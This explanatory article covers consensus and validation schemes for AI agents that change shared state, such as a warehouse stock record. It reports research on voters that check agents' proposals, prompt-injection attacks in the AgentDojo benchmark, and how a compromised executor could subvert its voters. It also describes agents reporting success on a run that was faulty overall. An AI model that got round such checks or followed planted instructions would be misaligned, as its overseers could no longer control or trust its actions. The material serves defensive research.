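# Consensus Mechanisms for AI Agents That Propose Changes to Shared State

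## What it means for AI agents to agree on a change

A consensus mechanism is a procedure that lets several participants agree on one version of something they share, even though messages arrive late, machines fail and some participants may lie. Computer scientists developed these procedures for databases and file systems with copies on many machines. In 2025 and 2026, several papers applied them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (a system that generates text, including code and commands) to plan and act with little supervision. These agents can edit databases, code repositories and cloud settings that other agents depend on. If every agent could change these directly, one agent's bad inference would immediately affect the others. Some systems therefore let agents only propose changes, which are carried out after a check or a vote.

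### The parts of the system

Suppose five AI agents keep the stock record of a warehouse. The record is their *shared state*, the data that all five can read and change. None of them can edit it directly. To change it, an agent submits a *proposal*, such as "add 15 pumps", which has no effect yet. The proposal goes into a *ledger*, an append-only list of proposals, votes and decisions in one fixed order. Anyone can use the ledger to reconstruct how the record reached its current state.

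The agents then act as *validators*, the general name for any program, model or agent that approves or rejects proposals. Even twenty lines of code that reject negative stock would qualify. The *acceptance rule* defines when a proposal passes. In the warehouse, it requires three approvals out of five, counting the proposer's own vote. Any three approving votes make a *quorum*, a set of votes sufficient for a decision. Once a quorum exists, the system writes the decision to the ledger as a *commit*. The proposal then takes effect, and every copy of the record changes accordingly. A vote can result in a *false acceptance*, which commits a bad proposal, or a *false rejection*, which turns down a good one.

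*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a working version of this arrangement for cloud infrastructure. An agent writes its intended change as a formal contract and attaches the observations and tool results it relied on. Validators from different model families, which have read-only access, return signed votes. A separate gate verifies the signatures and the quorum, and only the gate can change the infrastructure.

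### The same record and the right record

People use the word "consensus" to mean either that all participants hold the same record, with the same changes in the same order, or that the accepted change is correct. A system can keep every participant's record identical and still accept an incorrect change.

Suppose the warehouse record shows 40 pumps. A lorry brings 15 more, but the supplier has misprinted the delivery note, which lists 51. The agent at the goods entrance proposes adding 51 pumps. The other four check the delivery note, see 51 and approve. The proposal commits, and all five copies now read 91, although there are only 55 pumps on the shelves. An auditor who compares the copies, or replays the whole ledger, will find nothing wrong.

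Classical theory deals mostly with the first question. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list its three standard guarantees: validity (the group decides on a value that a correct participant proposed), agreement (no two correct participants decide differently) and termination (every correct participant eventually decides). The 51 pumps satisfy all three if "correct" means only that an agent followed the protocol. Ruan and colleagues also give an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to an arithmetic problem whose answer is 13, and a majority vote taken at that moment settles on 17.

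Castro and Liskov (1999) point out in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that a faulty client of their replicated file system can still write garbage to a shared file, and everyone will then see the same garbage. They recommend access control to limit the damage, which helps against intruders but not against an authorised agent that has misread a document. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) observe in *LogAct* that in most replicated systems the voters decide the order of commands, but not whether a command should run.

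He and Yu describe a more troubling case than the pumps. A database agent needs disk space and finds a directory named "active" among the backups. It takes the name to mean backups still in preparation and issues a command to delete the contents, but the directory holds the only live restore points. The command is well-formed and the agent has permission, so a consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every machine. In He and Yu's method, a panel of validators votes on the second question before that happens. In trials on 500 scenarios modelled on infrastructure work, the panel cut unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%. These results exclude the scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, which are likely the hardest for validators, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

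### How the copies stay identical

The usual technique for keeping copies consistent is *state machine replication*. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, treats a service as a set of variables (here, the stock figures) and the commands that change them. Each of several computers holds a copy of the service. If every copy starts in the same state and receives the same commands in the same order, they will all do the same things and end in the same state, and if one computer fails, the others carry on. The consensus protocol's one job is to let the copies agree on each input, as Lampson (1996) describes in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus*.

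Order matters because commands can interfere with each other. Suppose the record shows 40 pumps and two proposals arrive together, one to ship 30 and one to ship 20, under a rule that stock can't fall below zero. A copy that handles the 30 first will refuse the 20 and show 10 pumps left, while one that handles the 20 first will refuse the 30 and show 20 left, even though both followed the rules. Two incoming deliveries can be handled in either order, and Schneider notes that a system may relax the ordering for commands that commute like this.

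The copies must also be *deterministic*, meaning that the same command in the same state always gives the same result. "Add 15 pumps" meets this requirement. "Correct the pump count to something plausible" does not if each copy uses its own language model to decide what is plausible, because a model samples its words from a probability distribution and may give different outputs for the same prompt. Schneider addressed a similar problem with sensors, whose readings depend on when they are taken, by having a client outside the state machine read the sensor and submit the reading as a command. Likewise, in the warehouse, the model does its reasoning before submitting a command, and the command contains a fixed number that ordinary code can apply to the ledger.

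### Faults and the guarantees against them

A participant with a *crash fault* stops responding. A participant with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including sending false messages, telling different participants different things, and conspiring with other faulty participants. Castro and Liskov name software errors as well as attacks as causes of Byzantine behaviour, so it doesn't require malice.

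Protocols offer two kinds of guarantee. *Safety* means that the system never decides anything forbidden. For example, two correct copies of the stock record must never commit different changes at the same place in the ledger. *Liveness* means that the system eventually reaches a decision. Safety alone is not enough, because a system could satisfy it by never committing anything.

Liveness is harder to guarantee than safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) restates the classical result that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. The other participants can't tell a crashed participant from a slow one. Practical protocols therefore assume that delays eventually stay within some bound, a condition known as partial synchrony. Castro and Liskov's protocol needs an assumption about delays only for liveness,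 so a bad network can delay its decisions but can't make correct copies disagree.

A consensus protocol needs 2*f* + 1 participants to survive *f* crash faults and 3*f* + 1 to survive *f* Byzantine faults. The Byzantine case requires *f* more because faulty participants may respond with false information. The lecture notes for the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems* give both figures. Five warehouse agents can therefore tolerate two crashes or one Byzantine agent. Tolerating two Byzantine agents would take seven.

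*S-Bus* (2026) already uses the smaller number for agents' shared state. It keeps three copies of its ledger with Raft, a common protocol for crash faults, and commits an entry once two of the three have acknowledged it. In a test that took one node down, all 100 commits survived. The three servers handle the agents' text as ordinary data, so the classical theory applies to them unchanged. The theory is harder to apply when the language models themselves are the participants.

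### Where language models strain the theory

Recording a model's output before anyone applies it keeps the copies of the shared state consistent even if the model isn't deterministic, but it doesn't help when models have to reach agreement by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) put small open models in groups and asked them to agree on a number that none of them had a stake in. Agreement was unreliable even with no faulty agent present, and larger groups did worse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found failures in groups that comfortably satisfied the 3*f* + 1 bound. These failures don't contradict the bound, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, because a model prompted to reach agreement isn't necessarily running that algorithm.

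The theory also assumes that faults are few and independent. Castro and Liskov state the independence assumption explicitly, and say that making it hold against an attacker requires different code, operating systems, passwords and administrators on each machine. Validators from one model family share training data and blind spots, and He and Yu argue that a single weakness can make them all fail identically. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), on medical agents that share their reasoning, adds that fabricated reasoning can be plausible enough to pass checks designed for obvious errors. Using diverse models doesn't fully prevent shared failures. In the warehouse, five models from five companies could all have relied on the same misprinted delivery note.

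Even when agents err independently, the number that are wrong can exceed a fixed *f*. Five participants can tolerate only one Byzantine fault, but if each of the five agents independently misjudges 5% of proposals, two or more will be wrong on the same proposal about 2.3% of the time.

What counts as faulty is the least clear of these matters. Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification, and counts how many components become faulty during a given interval. This works well for a disk or a server, but it is unclear what the specification is for an agent told to approve correct stock changes. If it is "send well-formed votes on time", the four agents that approved 51 pumps were all correct. If it is "vote correctly", all four were faulty that morning and may have been correct again by lunch, and over a month every agent in the warehouse will have been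 faulty at some point. To keep *f* meaningful, one has to count wrong votes separately for each proposal, and nobody knows that count when the vote closes.

### Treating a wrong answer as a crash

Some designs avoid the problem by classifying a model's mistake as a crash fault. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a job into small steps, runs each step several times on different models, groups answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. They argue that a model's errors count as crashes because the model isn't trying to defeat the vote, so 2*f* + 1 agents are enough, instead of the 3*f* + 1 needed for Byzantine faults.

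Crash faults and Byzantine faults differ in what the faulty participant may send, regardless of its intentions. A crashed agent sends nothing. If three of the five warehouse agents crash, the system loses liveness because the other two can't reach three approvals. The record stays at 40 pumps, and somebody notices that the system has stopped. If three agents confidently approve a false figure, the system loses safety because the figure commits, and nothing looks unusual.

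A protocol built for crashes also depends on every reply it receives being correct. Schneider works with *fail-stop* faults, a strict kind of crash that other components can detect, and observes that fail-stop processors produce only correct outputs, so a client can use the answer of any one that responds. Similarly, a crash-tolerant system of five agents can proceed after receiving three replies. But if two of the five agents are mistaken, the first three replies may include both of theirs, making the majority of those replies wrong.

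The number 2*f* + 1 can still be justified, though on different grounds. Schneider shows that if all copies have received the same requests, the majority output of 2*f* + 1 copies is right even when *f* of them are Byzantine, since the *f* + 1 correct copies outnumber the rest. The larger figure of 3*f* + 1 is needed when participants must also agree among themselves on what the requests were. Patel and colleagues use a central judge that waits for the samples and counts them, so a simple majority is a reasonable rule for their system, provided the judge works. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point for a three-agent majority vote, where the overall failure rate cannot fall below that of the vote counter, however many agents are added.

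How often more than *f* agents will be wrong at once depends on how correlated their errors are, though the crash label makes the answer look settled. Patel and colleagues assume independent errors. Under that assumption, five agents that each err 5% of the time produce a wrong majority in about 0.12% of cases, and the reported rate for thirteen agents is 3.4 defects per million. They state in an appendix that these figures follow from the binomial formula, so the headline result assumes independence. They also give a formula for correlated errors and report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With that correlation in the formula, thirteen agents may produce some 4,000 defects per million.

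Patel and colleagues also assume that agents which err will mostly err differently, so that wrong answers split the vote. That is plausible when the task is to extract a figure from an invoice, where there are many ways to be wrong. It gives no protection in a vote to approve or reject a proposal, because there is only one wrong answer and every mistaken validator gives it. In the formal version of the assumption, the upper limit on the probability that all the errors coincide is 1 when there are two possible answers, so it excludes nothing. They acknowledge that their method can't correct a bias common to all the agents.

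Ruan and colleagues handle the matter more carefully. Their protocol counts only silence as a crash and makes a separate assumption about quality, that an agent that reads the other agents' solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. The protocol's safety proof depends on this assumption, which they tested by letting a weak model (Llama 3.1-8B) read the reasoning of a stronger one (DeepSeek-R1). On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weak model rose from 3% correct to 54.4%. The stronger model had started at 70%, so the assumption held only part of the time.

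Unlike Patel and colleagues, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an honest but mistaken agent as Byzantine, because other agents can't tell it from a hostile one. This is the sounder choice for counting votes. It is somewhat pessimistic, since an agent that has merely misread a delivery note will usually send everyone the same wrong vote, whereas a hostile one might send different votes to different agents. It also doesn't solve the independence problem, since neither bound covers cases like that of the pumps, where all five agents were wrong together.

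## The shared log: from proposal to committed change

A vote protects shared state only if no agent can act before the vote is decided. LogAct, built by Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta, enforces this by splitting an agent into separate programs that coordinate through a shared log. One program proposes actions but can't carry them out, and another carries out an action only after its approval is recorded in the log.

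### The life cycle of a proposal

Suppose a warehouse agent built this way receives an order for 25 pumps. The order goes through four steps:

1. The *driver* reads the order from the ledger and asks a language model what to do. It appends the model's answer, along with an *intention* (LogAct's term for a proposal) to remove 25 pumps from the record.
2. The *voters*, which are the validators, read the intention, check it and append their votes.
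3. The *decider* applies the acceptance rule to the votes and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. The *executor* reads the commit, makes the change and appends the result. The driver passes the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

After an abort, the executor does nothing and the driver passes the rejection to the model. An agent has at most one intention open at a time. Logging adds little overhead. In a 30-second test in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small program, the log grew to about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions. Running the language model took most of the time.

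Every entry in the ledger has a type, such as intention, vote, commit or result, and permissions depend on the type. A voter can read intentions and append votes. The executor can read commits and append results, but cannot append votes or commits.

The acceptance rule is also an entry in the ledger. An administrator changes it by appending a *policy* entry, and all the programs switch rules at that point in the ledger. The rule can be to commit everything without a vote, to follow the first vote that arrives, or to require approval from a combination of voters, such as both a rule-based voter and a model-based one. Policy entries can also change what an individual voter allows, for instance by permitting the deletion of temporary files. Only administrators can append them, because an agent with that permission could switch the voting off.

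### What a wrong approval can damage

Balakrishnan and colleagues define three properties. Let *I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₙ be the committed intentions in order, *E*₀ the initial environment, and *E*ₖ the environment after the executor has supposedly carried out the first *k* intentions.

- *Consistency* holds if, for every *k*, *E*ₖ is what results from faithfully executing *I*₁ to *I*ₖ on *E*₀. In other words, the log is a true account of what happened.
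- *Safety* holds if faithful execution keeps every *E*ₖ within *S*, a set of conditions that an administrator supplies, such as "stock never falls below zero".
- *Enforced-Safety* is the same property for the conditions that the voters actually enforce, which only approximate *S*.

The misprinted delivery note shows how the last two differ. If the administrator's conditions include "the record matches the shelves", adding 51 pumps violates Safety. The voters can only compare the proposal with the note, so Enforced-Safety and Consistency both hold.

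The consequences of a wrong approval depend on what the action changes. Usually it changes only the environment, as with the pumps. Safety fails, but the log remains accurate and the voters continue to work. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this the benign case, though the term somewhat understates the possible harm, since it would also cover deleting an entire production system.

An action can also alter the executor so that it reports results that never happened, in which case consistency fails. The log still contains only properly approved intentions, so an auditor can compare the log with the environment and find the discrepancy.

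The worst action to approve by mistake is one that alters the voters or the decider, because a single such approval would end all later checking. An executor that could replace the voters with ones it controls, or append votes in their name, could get every later proposal approved.

LogAct blocks this by running the executor on separate infrastructure, under a different identity. The executor runs code written by a language model, so LogAct is designed on the assumption that it might do anything. But the executor can't reach the machines that hold the voters' code, and its identity doesn't have permission to vote. A voter can still approve an action it shouldn't, but that action can't change how the next vote works.

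The executor might still influence a model-based voter through text. An attacker can plant instructions in a document or web page in the hope that a model will follow them, a technique known as *prompt injection*. LogAct therefore gives model-based voters no access to the environment by default, although access would help them vote well. Planted text can still reach them through the log, which contains the results of earlier actions. The separation was also looser in the experiments than in the design, because the driver ran alongside the executor, although the voters and decider ran as separate processes.

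### The AgentDojo test

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. They applied the voters to an unnamed model from 2024 and ran a newer model without voters for comparison. *Attack success* is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Usefulness* is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

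| Setup | Attack success | Usefulness | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no defence | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based and model-based voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no defence | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based voter blocked every unwanted action. The remaining 1.4% of attacks required only a reply from the agent, so they produced no intention for the voter to vote on. But the rules also blocked many legitimate actions, which is why usefulness fell so far.

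The second voter used the same 2024 model and was meant to overrule mistaken rejections. It ran only when the rules had rejected an intention, and approval from either voter was enough to commit. Attack success stayed at 1.4%, even though an extra voter under this rule can only let more through, and usefulness recovered almost completely. Compared with no defence, the two voters together took 82% more time and 13% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Most of the delay came from the rule-based voter, and adding the model-based one increased the time by only 15%.

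The 1.4% is little evidence that the rules would stop new attacks. A language model wrote them after examining the 2024 model's runs on the benchmark, so they were fitted to the attacks they were tested on. The newer model resisted every attack without any voters, so the benchmark can't show whether voters would add anything to a current model. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the newer model's developers trained it against known attacks and perhaps on AgentDojo itself.

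### Two valid proposals that conflict

LogAct's definitions assume that only one agent changes the environment. Each agent has its own log, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave coordinating several agents to future work. The warehouse has five agents sharing one stock record, so it needs a way to coordinate them now.

Suppose the record shows 40 pumps. Two agents each read 40, and each proposes to remove 25 for a different customer. The validators check each proposal against the 40 and find that 15 would remain. Each proposal is valid alone, so both commit, and the record ends at minus 10.

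The outcome would be worse if the agents had written "set the stock to 15" instead of "remove 25". The record would end at 15, which looks normal, even though 50 pumps had been promised from a stock of 40. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a command a *blind write* because it sets a value regardless of the previous one.

The fault occurred because the validators tested the stock limit when they voted, and the stock changed before execution. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a voter can't safely approve a subtraction from the current value alone. The voter can only check that the proposal contains its own safeguard.

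Each agent acted on a *stale read*, a value that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. Language-model agents are especially prone to this because what they read stays in their context, the text that the model works from. They treat it as true until they read the value again or are notified of a change, which may be many minutes later.

Lyu and colleagues measured a subtler example on Kubernetes, a system for running software services. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version. Another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second read the service's version number before the first had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but they left a trial copy of the faulty version ready to receive customer traffic at the next release. No single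 step was a mistake, and the copy would have ended up on the correct version if either agent had finished before the other started.

That comparison is the usual test of correctness for concurrent work. A run is *serializable* if its result matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some sequence. The two pump orders fail the test because an agent going second would have read 15, which is not enough to remove 25.

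### Ways to handle conflicts

There are several ways to prevent or resolve such conflicts, most of them borrowed from databases and software development.

| Method | How it works | The two removals of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | An agent reserves the record before reading it, and the others wait | The second agent waits, then reads 15 |
| Version check with retry (*optimistic concurrency*) | A proposal commits only if the data behind it hasn't changed | The second proposal fails, and its agent starts again from 15 |
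| Conditional write | The proposal contains a condition that code tests at the moment of the change | "Remove 25 if at least 25 remain" succeeds once and fails once |
| Division of the state | Each agent may change only its own part | One agent handles all pump orders in turn |
| Merge queue | Finished changes wait in line, and each must pass tests on top of those before it | The second removal fails its test |
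| Data type that merges automatically | Copies accept changes in any order and arrive at the same value | Every copy shows minus 10 |

Locks and version checks both work in principle, but they are wasteful when the agents are language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, notes that a database transaction takes microseconds while a language model takes seconds to minutes. A lock therefore blocks other agents for a long time, and a failed version check discards a lot of work that has already been paid for.

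Lyu and colleagues measured both costs on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict heavily, with ten trials per pair. Without coordination, the agents got only 13% of trials right. Locks and version checks made the results far more reliable but saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after the other. Locks were only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns, because the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for something the other had locked. Version checks were 0.93 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.83 times the tokens, with 0.95 restarts per trial. Agents tend to read widely before they start work, so they either lock a lot of shared state or rely on a lot that other agents can change. Agents whose tasks seldom overlap would lose much less than the agents in these trials.

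*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) is more favourable to locks. Based on 900 sessions with GPT-4o, it recommends them where wasted model output is a bigger problem than missed collaboration. In its version of locking, though, an agent that can't get the lock drops the operation instead of waiting, which saves tokens because the work is never done. In the warehouse example, the second customer's order would be lost unless somebody resubmitted it.

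The same experiments revealed a case that version checks miss. In three sessions out of 100, an agent read a ticket and passed on a judgement about it, and the ticket then changed. The agent had written nothing to the shared state, so there was no write to check. The same applies to a validator, which reads the state and produces only a vote. To be safe, a vote should therefore record which version of the state the validator read.

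Even then, the system needs a record of what an agent has read. *S-Bus* reconstructs this record from the agent's web requests, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it couldn't detect 74% of the reads on one software workload.

Their own method relies on the agents' judgement. The system fixes an order for the agents in advance and lets them all work at once. If one agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. This ran 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change was relevant. That error rate may be acceptable for a complicated configuration task, but relying on judgement makes little sense for a stock limit, which a conditional write enforces exactly and with almost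 no overhead.

A conditional write is also more precise than a version check. If a delivery of 15 pumps arrives while an agent is preparing its proposal, a version check rejects the removal because the number has changed, even though stock has increased. The condition "at least 25 remain" still passes. But someone has to know the condition in advance and express it in code, which is easy for a stock count and hard for a judgment such as "this design still makes sense".

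Dividing the state prevents agents from overwriting each other, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. One of the two Kubernetes agents repaired existing services, and the other only created a new one. They never changed the same thing, but the result was still wrong because of what they had read.

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge changes automatically and guarantee that all copies end up identical. They suit changes that commute, such as adding notes to a list. Subtractions also commute, so a simple CRDT counter would merge both pump orders without conflict and arrive at minus 10 in every copy.

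Merge queues are mainly a tool for code. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, compares text line by line, so it can miss conflicts in meaning. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes and the program breaks. *Claim Plane* (2026) notes that giving agents separate copies of a repository keeps their files apart but doesn't show that their changes are compatible. A merge queue catches such problems if the tests cover them, but every change has to go through that one queue.

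### What happened in teams of coding agents

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has tried most of these methods on its own agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a team of equal agents that claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some also held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help.

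Locks worked better in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini had 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. One likely reason this worked better is that each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, while Cursor's covered a file that every agent needed. Using Git to settle the claims probably also helped.

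Carlini's agents ran into trouble when they could no longer divide the work into separate tasks. Asked to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and leaving a different set of files to each agent's compiler, so that the agents found different bugs.

At Cursor, Lin replaced the locks with version checks, which were simpler and more robust. But the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the difficult parts. In the final design, planners hand out tasks and workers complete them on their own copies of the code.

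For a while, an *integrator* agent checked all the work before it went in, much like a merge queue. It soon became a bottleneck for the hundreds of workers, so Lin removed it. Requiring every commit to be fully correct caused similar delays, because one small error could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin dropped that requirement too, and the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. He describes the remaining error rate as small and steady but gives no figure, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the system lost by going faster.

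This is a serious argument against checking every proposal, but it depends on errors being easy to fix. The next agent can repair a broken commit, and Lin suggests a final clean-up on a separate branch before release. If each commit to a stock record sends out a lorry, there is no draft stage in which to correct mistakes.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that the choice of model strongly affects how many proposed changes get merged. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game, submitting their changes as pull requests (proposals to merge code). The share of requests merged fell as the teams grew, most steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged, often because the requests conflicted and the agents abandoned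 them. Teams of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged far more, but largely because the agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate did not indicate a good product, since all the games were bad.

Agents may not need to work in parallel at all. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to others in the same workspace. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, the single agent did as well or better. Delegation helped more on hard tasks, at least with older models. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 77%, but it added only 2 points for the newer GPT-6.1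 Sol. Using one agent may therefore be the best way to control concurrency in much coding work.

### Recovery after a failure

A shared log makes recovery easy for any program whose state comes entirely from the log. LogAct's decider can restart from a saved snapshot and read the later entries. Two deciders can run at once, because they will reach the same decisions and the executor ignores duplicates. The driver can recover in the same way without regenerating the model's past outputs, since the log contains them. Two drivers would produce competing proposals, though, so a new driver first appends an entry to announce itself, and the other programs ignore anything the old driver appends after that.

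The executor is harder to recover because it acts on the outside world. Suppose it removes 25 pumps and crashes before logging the result. The log then contains a commit without a result, just as it would if the executor had crashed before doing anything. Repeating the command might remove the pumps twice, so LogAct never repeats it automatically. The restarted executor reports that it has restarted, and the driver prompts the model to inspect the environment and propose a repair, which goes through the voters like any other action.

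Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of recovery on an agent that was computing checksums, short codes that identify a file's contents, for 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 because it was too slow. A second agent read the log, checked the output file to see how much was done, and found the inefficient code. It spent about half a minute on this and then finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. This was an easy case because computing a checksum twice does no harm. The recovery agent's actions also committed without a vote.

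The agent had to look at the output file because a log contains only what a program successfully wrote to it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence of what an agent did.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly after a change has already taken effect. There must be a full record of that state, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version.

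Restoring an old copy can also destroy later work. Suppose an agent wrongly removes 25 pumps from a stock of 40, and a delivery then adds 10. Restoring the old figure of 40 would erase the delivery, when the correct stock is 50. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same effect in a small database. Removing a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row added to the table since.

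The alternative is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. Adding 25 pumps back gives the correct 50. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to *sagas*, a database technique that breaks a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. Compensation suits an append-only ledger because the correction is another proposal.

Systems differ in where the undo operation comes from. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for an undo agent to reverse. Lyu and colleagues require every tool to save, before it acts, whatever it will need to undo the action. For example, a tool that deletes a database must first copy the contents, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards.

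*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that compensation can fail. If an agent wrongly adds 15 pumps to a stock of 40 and another agent then sells 50, removing the 15 is the right correction, but it leaves the record at minus 10 because the second agent has already relied on the error.

### Actions with no undo

Some actions can't be fully undone. An agent can't unsend an email or make a customer forget a confidential price, and a refund doesn't reverse everything that followed from a payment. In the warehouse, adding 25 to the record corrects the number but doesn't bring back a lorry that has already left with the pumps.

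Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are, and placed 115 in the least reversible class. That figure is rough, because when one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the rest were for less reversible classes.

The main precaution is to delay such actions. Lyu and colleagues hold them back until every agent earlier in the order has committed, so that no earlier change can invalidate them. *Cordon* (2026) puts them in an *outbox*, makes the reversible changes on a private copy, and releases both only after checking the whole task. Delaying an action works for a confirmation email, but less well when the agent needs a response before it can continue, such as a payment reference from a bank.

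A restart can also cause an agent to send a payment twice, if it returns to a state saved before the payment and has no memory of sending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called ACRFence that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible actions and consulting it after a restart. Someone still has to identify the irreversible actions in advance.

Few systems offer even the simpler kinds of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

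## Agreement when some agents are faulty

If a single machine holds the shared log, the log can be lost when that machine fails, and whoever controls the machine can rewrite the log. Systems therefore keep copies on several servers, which have to agree on every entry. Tolerating *f* Byzantine faults requires 3*f* + 1 servers, because any two quorums must overlap in at least one correct server.

### Why one Byzantine fault takes four servers

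Suppose *n* servers hold copies of the warehouse ledger and up to *f* of them are Byzantine. Two agents have each proposed removing 25 pumps from a stock of 40, and both proposals are competing for entry 12. An honest server votes for only one proposal per entry. A Byzantine server can vote for both, sending one vote to some servers and the opposite vote to others. Let *q* be the number of votes that commits a proposal. It has to meet two conditions:

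- *Liveness.* The *f* Byzantine servers may never answer, and the others can't tell a silent server from a slow one. The remaining *n* − *f* must be able to commit without them, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*.
- *Safety.* Two quorums of *q* votes, drawn from only *n* servers, share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If every shared member were Byzantine, all of them could vote for both proposals, and both would commit as entry 12. The overlap must therefore contain at least *f* + 1 servers, so that at least one is honest.

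When *q* is at its maximum of *n* − *f*, two quorums share at least *n* − 2*f* servers. This overlap is guaranteed to be at least *f* + 1 only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 servers, a quorum is 2*f* + 1 and two quorums share at least *f* + 1. A server that only crashes never votes twice, so for crash faults an overlap of one server is enough, and the system needs only 2*f* + 1 servers.

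With four servers and one fault, a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least two servers, and at most one of those can be Byzantine. With three servers, a quorum could only be two. If B were Byzantine and voted for both orders, A and B could commit the first while B and C committed the second.

A fifth server doesn't help much, because it raises the quorum to four and still allows only one fault. The warehouse's rule of three approvals out of five would be unsafe here, because two sets of three may have only one agent in common, and that agent could be the faulty one. Three approvals may be a sensible test of whether a proposal is good, but fixing its place in the ledger takes four votes.

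All this assumes that messages can be late. If every message arrived within a known time, a server could wait until it had heard from every honest server. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) explains that protocols that assume messages arrive on time typically wait for only *f* + 1 out of 2*f* + 1 participants, because a single honest participant can inform the rest. These protocols also need digital signatures and a trusted list of everyone's keys. Without such a list, the limit of 3*f* + 1 applies even when messages arrive on time. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) traces this to the attacker's ability to simulate many honest participants.

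### One round of PBFT

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, uses these quorums. One server at a time acts as the *primary*, which puts requests in order. Suppose servers 0 to 3 keep the ledger, server 0 is the primary, server 3 is faulty, and an agent submits "remove 25 pumps".

1. *Pre-prepare.* The primary assigns the request to entry 12 and sends this assignment to the other servers.
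2. *Prepare.* Each server that accepts the assignment, and has accepted nothing else for entry 12, announces this to all the others. A server moves on when it knows that three servers, including the primary and itself, back the same request.
3. *Commit.* The server then announces that it is ready to commit. Once it holds three matching announcements, its own included, it removes the pumps from its copy.
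4. *Reply.* Each server sends the result to the agent, which accepts it when two servers have sent the same answer. At most one of the two can be faulty.

Servers 0, 1 and 2 can complete every step without server 3, whatever it sends.

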